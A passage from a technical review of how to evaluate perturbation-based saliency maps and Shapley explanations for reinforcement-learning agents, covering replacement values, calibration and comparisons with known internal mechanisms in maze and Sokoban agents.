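Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a remedy called Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the M methods under every acceptable setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages the ranks:

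r = (1 / |A|) × Σ R(a) / M

Here R(a) is a method's rank under setting a, and |A| is the number of settings. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, followed by Kernel SHAP with 0.31 and gradient maps with 0.41. The 0.02 gap between the first two means little, because Kernel SHAP's rank had a standard deviation of 0.31.

This makes it harder for a method to win because of one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. Two of the three replacements in this study were noise, so noise counted twice as much as blur. The ranks also depend on which other methods are compared, and they don't show the size of each win. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the settings badly could make manipulation easier.

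### When fidelity criteria disagree

The dependence on replacement values was still a problem in 2026. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* calculated deletion scores for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The table compares the scores of its two strongest methods with those of random maps, and lower scores are better.

| Replacement | Random maps | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
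|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The two methods change order, but the differences between their scores are too small to matter. The gap between their scores and those of random maps changes much more. The best maps score barely better than random ones when patches are painted black, but much better when attention masking removes the patches from the transformer's calculation.

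The black and white values lay far outside the range of the scans, so the network was probably reacting to strange images regardless of what the map had marked. This isn't an argument against using black in Atari, where the background is often black. The same explanation fits the Atari results with noise better, since random maps sometimes did about as well there as the best tuned ones. Attention masking can't be used on an ordinary DQN, which has no attention layers. A test that separates real maps from random ones is more useful, but it may still rank the real ones wrongly.

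The same study found that deletion and insertion can rank methods differently. With attention masking, Grad-SAM scored slightly better than HiResCAM on deletion (0.412 against 0.417, lower is better), but HiResCAM scored better on insertion (0.583 against 0.525, higher is better). The confidence intervals overlap in both tests, so this reversal could be due to chance.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a constructed example without this uncertainty. A model has four input features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each mark two features as important.

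| Marked features | Output with only these kept | Output with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

Sufficiency measures how well the marked features support the output on their own. By this criterion, marking features 2 and 3 is better than marking 3 and 4, because it preserves an output of 7 instead of 6. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the marked features are removed. By this criterion, marking 3 and 4 is better, because removing them leaves an output of 1, while removing 2 and 3 leaves 5. Sufficiency resembles the early part of an insertion curve, and comprehensiveness resembles the early part of a deletion curve.

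Occlusion, which hides one feature at a time (first row), ranks features 1 and 2 highest because removing them causes the largest individual falls. This explanation comes last by both criteria, which should concern anyone who uses occlusion. It comes first by a third criterion, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of each perturbation (here, the removal of one feature). Each of the three criteria therefore ranks a different explanation of the same output first.

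Tomsett and colleagues treat disagreement between scores as a sign of unreliability. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can mean that the output depends on the marked features or that these features are enough to produce it, and each criterion tests a different claim. Their example proves that scores can disagree without measurement error, but it can't show how much of the disagreement in real studies arises this way. In the MRI study, noise could explain the disagreement equally well.

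For an agent, the two claims correspond to practical questions. In Pac-Man, removing a ghost tests whether the agent would move differently without it, and keeping only the ghost tests whether the ghost alone is enough to trigger the move. Averaging the two results would not answer either question.

### When the map and the score share a replacement value

A saliency map can score well because the scoring method alters the input in the same way as the method that produced the map. Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their benchmark because it resembles the way perturbation-based methods make their maps. If an occlusion map and a deletion score both replace pixels with black, part of the test repeats the measurements that produced the map, so a high score is partly a result of this overlap.

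In the relational-database study, for example, three of the four methods replace a hidden column with the mean for numbers and text, the median for dates and the most frequent value for categories. The study's fidelity measures use the same replacements. The fourth method, Mask Learning, instead blends in values from randomly chosen rows.

Evaluating single-column ablation this way is fully circular at the first step, when only the top-ranked column is replaced. The method scores a column's importance by the average absolute change in the prediction after replacing that column. Fidelity⁺, one of the fidelity measures, is the average absolute change after replacing the top-ranked columns. If both use the same rows, they are equal for a single column, so no other method can beat single-column ablation at that step. Its top score there would follow from the definitions and provide no information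 about the network.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that the three methods with shared replacements often had similar rankings and fidelity scores, while Mask Learning frequently differed. They point out the overlap in replacement values, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. Mask Learning also has a different aim, which is to find a group of columns that is jointly sufficient. In some tasks it gave many columns the maximum score, and the researchers broke these ties alphabetically, so column names could affect its fidelity score.

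A cleaner experiment would run every method with both kinds of replacement and score each result with both. If the advantage of the three methods disappeared when the score used random rows, the shared replacement would be the likely cause. The Pac-Man colour swap followed this design for occlusion, and the winner changed with the colour.

Using different replacements for the map and the score removes the circularity, but a low score then doesn't show that the map is wrong. A map that correctly describes the effect of black patches may score badly in a test that uses noise, because noise affects the network differently.

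### Defences and their limits

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores, on several datasets and models, and investigating why the scores disagree. The scores need to differ in how they alter the input. Insertion and deletion with black replacement both depend on how the network responds to black, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between scores with different replacements. When the scores conflict, the researcher still has to decide which one fits the research question, as the four-feature example shows.

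Before making any maps, a researcher can write down which output the score tracks, what replaces the hidden pixels, how many pixels change at each step and which frames count. The researcher can then vary the map's settings while keeping the test the same. This prevents the most obvious form of manipulation, which is choosing a score because of its results, but it doesn't ensure that the original choice was a good one.

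Reporting a range shows readers how much depends on these choices. For an agent, a useful report would give the lowest and highest scores over several seeds and acceptable score settings, along with how often each method scores best on individual frames. Bansal and colleagues also propose treating sensitivity to settings as a measure of quality. Used alone, this measure would be risky because blank or heavily smoothed maps could do well. Researchers also need to fix the list of settings in advance, because adding implausible settings makes every method look unstable and leaving out inconvenient ones makes a favoured method look stable.

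Averaging maps is another option. Tětková and colleagues put the maps from different methods on a common scale and took the mean. By many of their measures, the mean map did better than the map from a randomly chosen method, and they suggest it as a relatively safe choice when there is little time for testing. But an average of a black-occlusion map and a blur map doesn't describe the effect of either change, and an error that all the methods share will remain in the mean.

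Replacing the altered parts of an image with more plausible content, or recalibrating the network's outputs on altered images, could reduce the errors that unfamiliar inputs cause. Neither would settle whether a good map should mark what is necessary for the agent's decision or what is sufficient for it. Even with plausible replacements, maps could still score higher if they were made with the same replacement used to score them.

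## Replacing hidden features with plausible values

A network trained on ordinary game frames is not trained to treat a black or blurred region as missing information, so it computes Q-values for the altered frame as it would for any other. If the Q-value falls, the hidden object may have mattered, or the network may have responded poorly to an unfamiliar kind of image. As an example of the second case, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". A saliency map of a real dog photograph would then partly show how the classifier handles black pixels.

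Tuning the replacement value doesn't solve this problem, because the scores used for tuning, such as insertion, are also computed on altered frames. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid the arbitrary choice. One is to fill the hidden region with values that occur in real data and average the network's output over them. The other is to keep the black patch or blur and correct the network's confidence afterwards.

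### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

Let C be the set of features that stay visible, x_C their values in the current input, and v(C) the output assigned to that partial input. There are three common definitions of v(C):

- Fixed replacement sets every hidden feature to a chosen value, such as black, and runs the network once.
- Marginal replacement draws the hidden features from other real inputs, ignoring what is visible, and averages the outputs. Much of the literature calls this "interventional" or "off-manifold".
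- Conditional replacement averages only over real inputs that match the visible features. Other names for it are "observational" and "on-manifold".

Suppose Pac-Man is in the top left corner of a frame and the ghosts are hidden. Marginal replacement inserts ghosts from any recorded frame, while conditional replacement uses only frames that match everything still visible, including Pac-Man's position.

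Researchers usually combine these definitions with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and crediting each with the change in v when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For n features it is:

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over all sets C without i

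With two features there are only two orders, so the credit for the first is:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The credits always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything hidden.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the definition of v matters. A network receives two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁, ignoring x₂. During play, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The current input is (1, 1).

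| Replacement | v, both hidden | v, only x₁ visible | v, only x₂ visible | v, both visible | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows for marginal and conditional replacement differ only when x₂ is the visible feature. Marginal replacement then sets x₁ to 0 half the time, producing the input (0, 1), which never occurs in play. Conditional replacement always sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ is always 1 in play when x₂ is 1. This gives x₂ half the credit, although the network ignores it. Plausible inputs therefore don't guarantee that a map shows what the network uses.

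Marginal replacement has the opposite weakness, since its credits can depend on the network's outputs for inputs that never occur. Suppose a second network differs from the first only in returning 11 for one such input, (1, 0). The two networks behave identically in play, but marginal replacement now gives x₁ a credit of 3 and x₂ a credit of −2.5. Conditional replacement still gives 0.25 to each.

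The example also shows why conditional replacement works badly with ordinary occlusion, which hides one region at a time. Hiding x₁ alone changes nothing, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂, and hiding x₂ alone changes nothing either, so the map is blank. In an Atari frame, the contents of a 2-pixel patch can usually be inferred from the surrounding pixels, and also from the three older frames in the stack if the patch covers only the newest one. An accurate conditional replacement would therefore almost restore the original pixels. Conditional replacement needs larger regions or, as with Shapley values, many regions hidden together.

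### Shapley values for agents

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* and the 2025 framework that extends it use mainly conditional replacement. Beechey and colleagues reject a fixed placeholder because an agent that never met it in training has no reason to interpret it as "unknown". They weight each state by how often the agent visits it. If p(s′ | s_C) is the share of visits to state s′ among all visits that match the visible features, the three things they explain are:

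- Behaviour: the probability of action a, averaged over matching states, Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a).
- Prediction: the estimated state value, averaged in the same way, Σ p(s′ | s_C) V(s′).
- Outcome, or performance: the expected return if the agent uses the averaged action probabilities whenever it is in state s and its normal policy everywhere else.

Their road-sign example shows how far these can differ. A vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives a direction and a distance. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the vehicle turns right, although turning left would be just as quick. The second reads "left, 2 miles", and only left is correct. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for arriving.

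| Junction | What is explained | All hidden | All visible | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Actual return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
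| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction affects the vehicle's actions but not its performance. It also lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the vehicle is still far from its destination. Direction and distance share the credit equally because either one identifies the junction. If the vehicle reads only the direction and turns at random without it, the credit for turning right becomes 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, the same split as in the two-feature example.

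Weighting by visits makes the scores depend on which states the agent visits as well as on its network. In a small grid world from the 2023 paper, two squares share an x-coordinate but require different moves. An optimal agent never enters one of them, so x alone is enough to choose the right move in the other, and x contributes exactly twice as much to performance as y. If the agent sometimes started in the unvisited square, the scores would change even if its policy stayed the same.

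The weighting also means that a game can't be summarised by averaging the signed scores over a long recording, because every object would look irrelevant. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's credit for a given action averages to zero over all the states the agent visits, and that the same holds for predictions. In the road-sign example, direction gets +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 for turning right at the second.

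Shapley values have strong mathematical guarantees, but people can still misread them. The 2023 paper gave a detailed and plausible explanation of why a taxi's y-coordinate mattered more to its performance than its x-coordinate, but the 2025 paper reports that the two values had been swapped by accident. Beechey and colleagues also warn that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

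The examples are small because, as with chess pieces, the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Exact values could be calculated for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains one network to estimate v(C) and another to estimate the Shapley values. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01 on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values were available. The estimates were less accurate when the second network learned from the first one's approximations instead of exact values.

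The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged, but nobody could compare the result with exact values. A low training loss only shows that the second network has learned to explain the first. Grouping an Atari DQN's 28,224 inputs into patches would make the calculation easier, but someone would again have to choose the patches.

### True to the model or true to the data

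The disagreement over marginal and conditional replacement is mostly about what an explanation is for. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. A network's inputs cause its output, so the effect of an input is how the output changes when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, even though an observer who sees that x₂ = 1 can infer something about x₁.

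In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional replacement. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. Marginal replacement gave sex no importance in the second version, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both. If other features reveal a person's sex, a network can keep the same bias without using that input, and marginal scores will not show it.

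They also tested an outlier detector on artificial data where they knew the right explanation. Normal examples had 20 features that were noisy copies of one hidden value, and in outliers the first five copied the opposite value. A correct explanation should therefore give those five the highest scores. Marginal replacement failed for about a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and two-thirds when there was more. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

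This happened because mixing features from two normal examples creates new outliers. The detector correctly flagged these mixtures, so the marginal scores did describe its responses, but they explained poorly why it had flagged the original example.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. This result follows largely from the definitions, because in a linear model the marginal score of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes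 when the feature is set to the average.

In their second case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores found more of the 40 because they also assigned importance to genes the model had left out. Marginal scores had a similar benefit when the model instead spread its weights over correlated genes.

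For an agent, "the data" are the states it visits. Suppose a Pong agent used only the opponent's paddle to track the ball, as some agents seem to do. Conditional replacement would still assign importance to the ball, because the ball's position reveals the paddle's, so the map wouldn't reveal this shortcut. Marginal replacement would assign the ball no importance, but it requires showing the network states in which the paddle and ball don't match. Changing the game is a better test because play can continue, as in LazyEnemy, which holds the opponent still.

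Conditional maps also have a limit that more data can't remove. Two networks with the same outputs in every visited state get the same map, even if one uses x₁ and the other x₂. Such a map can show which information in the game correlates with the agent's decisions, but not how the network makes them. Marginal and fixed replacement can distinguish the two networks, but they may do so using inputs for which the networks' outputs mean little.

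Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws hidden features as marginal replacement does, discards combinations that a separate classifier labels implausible, and averages over the rest. This keeps the agent's strange behaviour on impossible inputs from affecting the scores. Taufiq and colleagues also found ManifoldShap much less sensitive to correlations than conditional replacement. But it doesn't help when two features always vary together. In the two-feature example, discarding (0, 1) and (1, 0) leaves only the inputs that conditional replacement uses, so each feature gets 0.25 again.

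The dispute was still open in 2026, when *Local Additive Feature Attribution* described the definition of v as often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of explanation and listed researchers who make opposite recommendations.

### Correcting the network's confidence

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) adjust the classifier's output and leave the altered image as it is. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Networks that are well calibrated on ordinary images can be badly calibrated on images with parts hidden.

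Their main theorem concerns how much a set of visible features S improves a classifier's predictions across a whole dataset, compared with hiding everything. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers, the improvement is:

improvement(S) = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The first term measures how far the output for a fully hidden image is from the true frequencies of the labels. The second is the mutual information between the label and the network's output when the network sees only S. If the network is perfectly calibrated under every perturbation, only the second term remains. Poor calibration can therefore make a feature look less useful than the information in the network's output justifies.

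A second theorem covers maps of single images, but it guarantees very little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated network is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, the square root alone is 4.9. Occlusion scores and Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and evidence for better maps of single images has to come from experiments.

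The method, ReCalX, extends temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the network less confident, and the most probable label stays the same for any positive T. ReCalX fits a separate T for each level of perturbation:

1. Divide the share of hidden features, from 0 to 100%, into ten equal bins.
2. Take 200 labelled validation images and make 10 perturbed copies of each for every bin.
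3. In each bin, choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy on those 2,000 copies.
4. When making a map, use the T that matches the share of the image each query hides.

The table shows the largest calibration error at any perturbation level for two ImageNet classifiers, where 0 is perfect.

| Classifier | Replacement | Uncorrected | One T for all levels | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
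| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Vision transformer | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

A single T fitted on ordinary images made the vision transformer worse. Blurring hidden features caused much smaller errors than setting them to zero for the transformer but not for ResNet50, so blurring isn't a safer replacement for every network.

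The evidence that better calibration gives more faithful maps is weaker. Decker and colleagues removed the features that Shapley values ranked highest in tabular data and retrained the networks without them. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. But retraining measures how useful a feature is to a new network, which may differ from how much the original network used it.

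ReCalX also made maps of photographs more stable under tiny changes to the input for every classifier and method compared. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper on ReCalX, reports that the maps also agreed more closely with the regions people consider important. Neither result shows that the maps are faithful to the classifier.

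ReCalX also cannot correct a network's error on a particular image. If the network responds to a grey patch in an empty corridor as if it were a ghost, ReCalX can lower the confidence of the output, but it does not remove that response.

### What calibration could mean for Q-values

A Q-value has no correct label, so a researcher has to choose what it should match, and the natural choice is the return. A Q-value of 20 for a perturbed frame would be calibrated if taking the action in the real game and then playing normally earned 20 on average across all perturbed frames with that value. Recorded play gives returns only for the actions the agent took. For other actions, the researcher would have to restore the game to that state, make the agent take the action and let it continue playing.

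Decker and colleagues extend their theory to networks that predict a probability distribution over a number, and report lower calibration errors on two regression datasets. An ordinary DQN returns one number per action instead of a distribution, so the extension doesn't apply directly. A simpler correction would be to fit, for each perturbation level, an increasing function that maps the network's Q-value to the average return.

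This correction would change very little for occlusion. Every patch of the same size hides the same share of the frame, so every query gets the same g, and the score becomes q(I) − g(q(I′)). Because g is increasing, the patches keep their ranking and the map keeps its insertion score, though its colours may change. The effect on RISE would probably be small too. With an 8 by 8 grid and a 50% chance of keeping each cell, most masks hide between 40% and 60% of the frame, which covers only two of the ten bins. The correction could improve Shapley values the most, because they compare nearly empty frames with nearly complete ones.

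The softmax over the Q-values could also be calibrated to the agent's own choice. If the softmax gave an action a probability of 80% on a set of perturbed frames, the agent would then take that action on 80% of the corresponding complete frames. This could give SARFA a reason to choose one scale of Q-values over another. But a DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the best T for complete frames is as close to zero as possible. The best T for lightly perturbed frames would probably also be very small, which would push most probabilities close to 0 or 1 and hide small effects.

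### The settings that remain

Each proposal replaces the choice of a colour with other choices.

| Proposal | New settings |
|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | Which recordings supply the values, how many samples to draw, which pixels to replace together |
| Conditional replacement | The model that estimates the hidden values or the average output, its training data, whose visits to count |
| ManifoldShap | The classifier of plausible inputs and its cutoff |
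| ReCalX | The original replacement value, the number of bins, the validation data, the target for calibration |

Frye and colleagues offer two models for conditional replacement. The first is a generative model that learns to fill in hidden features, and the researcher runs the original network on the results. The second is a network that learns to predict the original network's output directly from partial inputs. They found the second more stable and accurate but less flexible. Its errors also look the same on the map as properties of the agent. Training the agent itself on partly hidden frames would make this extra network unnecessary but would produce a different agent.

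A researcher can test some of these settings without looking at a saliency map, which is an advantage over choosing a colour. The conditional average is the prediction with the lowest mean squared error, so a researcher can compare two models' estimates of it by measuring their error on recorded frames not used in training. ReCalX can be tested similarly by measuring its calibration error on new images. These tests can't determine whether conditional replacement was the right choice, and their reliability is limited by the quality of the recordings. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* notes that in high-dimensional settings, stored experience only sparsely covers the states an agent visits. Few Atari frames will have an exact match for everything visible.

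Marginal replacement is much easier to try on Atari. A researcher can fill the patch with pixels from the same position in a few dozen other recorded frames, run the agent on each modified frame and average the Q-values. If the patch covers a moving ball, most other frames show plain background there, so the result should resemble black replacement in games with a black background. In an empty corridor, most replacements change nothing, which avoids the false objects that grey patches create. A patch on the score display would usually contain parts of other digits instead of a hole. With 2-pixel patches, those parts may not form a real digit, so it is better to replace the whole display at once.

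## Checking a map against known internal mechanisms

Plausible replacement values make altered frames more realistic, but the method still only compares inputs with outputs. As the two-pixel agent showed, such evidence can't establish mechanism match. For example, one agent might solve a set of mazes by working out a route and storing it, while another solves them using a move it has memorised for each pattern of walls. If their outputs agree on every frame a researcher tries, no saliency map or insertion score can tell them apart. Further perturbations may reveal a difference, unless the two agents compute the same function.

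Researchers can tell the two agents apart by changing something inside their networks. Erasing the stored route would make the first agent lose its way but would not affect the second. Researchers have used such interventions to identify reference mechanisms in only a few game-playing agents.

### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze network

An early case is a network that solves mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers (activations) that roughly follows the layout of the maze. They found 11 channels whose activity marked the cheese's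 position.

To test this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. In 200 mazes, they looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent's most probable action at that square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but they carry some other information too. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent towards the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

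On a scale where 1 means the agent is certain to head straight for the chosen square, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have ways of tracking it beyond these 11 channels. This limits the channels' value as a reference, because a map that marks the cheese when they have little effect might be wrong, or it might reflect a route through the network that nobody has found.

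An agent can also represent the cheese's location without choosing to move toward it. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* later found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions, such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside the training area, these channels often pointed to the top right instead of toward the cheese. They may therefore be a better reference than the cheese-tracking channels for a map meant to explain the agent's choice of direction.

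### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers know more about agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which has three recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one position per square of the level. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

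Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent plans ahead without having been given a model of the game. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw input, even though each received only the 32 numbers stored at that square.

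A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. A probe has a list of weights for each answer. They added the weights for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, which should change the agent's plan. For comparison, they did the same with random probes of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

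| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest in the third layer. Random probes often worked too, and their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so a single random probe would have been a poor control. For the box's route in the first layer, the advantage over random probes is much smaller.

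Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of another DRC agent without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them path channels. A typical path channel is active at the squares where a box will later move right. Some represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

The researchers tested the channel labels by erasing what a channel had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current frame. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of that gap comes from erasing more channels, but erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%. The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and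 recorded how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Edited part | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, spread over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures support this clearly for agent movement, but the gap for box movement is small. The agent-movement channels scored only 53.2% because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

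Judging from its weights, the network appears to build the plan by spreading activity from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, and when two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the plan remained in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They found similar channels and weights in four more agents trained from different random starting points.

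Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### What a matching map would have to show

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and the agent is about to push it down. A suitable reference variable is the activity of the box-down channels at the box's square minus that of the box-right channels. A saliency map matches this mechanism if it ranks squares by how much changing each one affects the agent's choice through that difference. Given the known mechanism, we would expect high scores for the box, its target and any wall that blocks one of the routes, but the measured ranking has to take priority over this expectation.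 If the shape of a distant wall affects the choice, a faithful map should mark that wall, even though this would look wrong to a person.

Some settings are easier to choose in Sokoban. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, each square is a single coloured pixel, so a region can be exactly one square. Replacement values also have a clear meaning. Painting a square in the floor colour removes whatever was there, and painting it in the wall colour builds a wall. Adding walls can also test empty squares, which blurring and piece removal can't do.

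A saliency map's scores still depend on which output the map is computed from. While the agent walks towards a box, moving the target may change the planned route without changing the next step. A map of the policy should then give the target a low score. To find out what the plan depends on, a researcher would have to compute the map from the path channels.

Even a correct map can't show a plan held in memory. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps before it moved. The picture stayed the same, but the plan decoded by the probes improved over the 15 extra ticks. As with the ball in Pong, a target could get a low score in a map of the current frame because the agent no longer needs to see it. One remedy is to make a second map by altering the level from the first step, so that the original version never enters the agent's memory. Squares that score much higher on the second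 map are probably ones the agent remembers.

A map also has only one score per square, so it can't separately represent two pushes planned for the same square, such as one to the right now and one down later. The map can show that both the box and the target matter, but not that the agent searches from both ends.

No published study appears to have compared perturbation-based maps with the path channels or the cheese-tracking channels. Bush and colleagues decided against using saliency maps because the maps can depend on subjective interpretation, citing Atrey and colleagues. The maze network would be easier to start with because it chooses each action from the current image alone.

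### Agents with built-in attention

Another approach is to design the agent so that part of its mechanism is visible. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained Atari agents whose decision-making part never receives the whole picture. A vision network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. The decision-making part sends four queries, and each query gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. What comes back is the weighted sum over all positions:

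answer = Σ (weight of position × content of position)

A position with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the answer. To check whether small weights mattered, Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of the largest one to zero in four games. The agents played about as well as before.

Mott and colleagues then compared the attention maps with blur maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the policy's blur map matched one of the four attention maps, and the state value's blur map matched another. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking perturbation-based maps against a known part of an agent. But they judged the match by eye, and they give no score, random maps or other blur settings for comparison.

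Attention is only a partial reference, because it shows where information enters the decision-making part of the agent but not what happens to it there. The positions are also less precise than they look. Based on the filter sizes and strides, each position draws on an area of about 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, and the vision network's memory also brings in earlier frames.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the blur map is wrong, either. Mott and colleagues found that some agents attend to a patch of empty space, which they call a trip wire, and react when a ball or bullet crosses it. The attention map shows that the agent is looking there, but a blur map has to leave the trip wire out while it is empty, because blurring only tests whether what is there now affects the output.

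*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) lists ten models with built-in attention, including its own. The only saliency measures in the list compare the maps with where human players look, so they don't test how faithful the maps are to the agent.

### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines the controls from these studies. Nobody has yet carried it out in full.

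1. Fix the question. Choose the decision to explain, the output that represents it, and what counts as removing a region.
2. Establish an internal variable by intervention. Changing it should change the agent's behaviour in the predicted direction, and random changes of the same size should do so much less often.
3. Measure which regions of the input affect the output through that variable. This gives the reference ranking.
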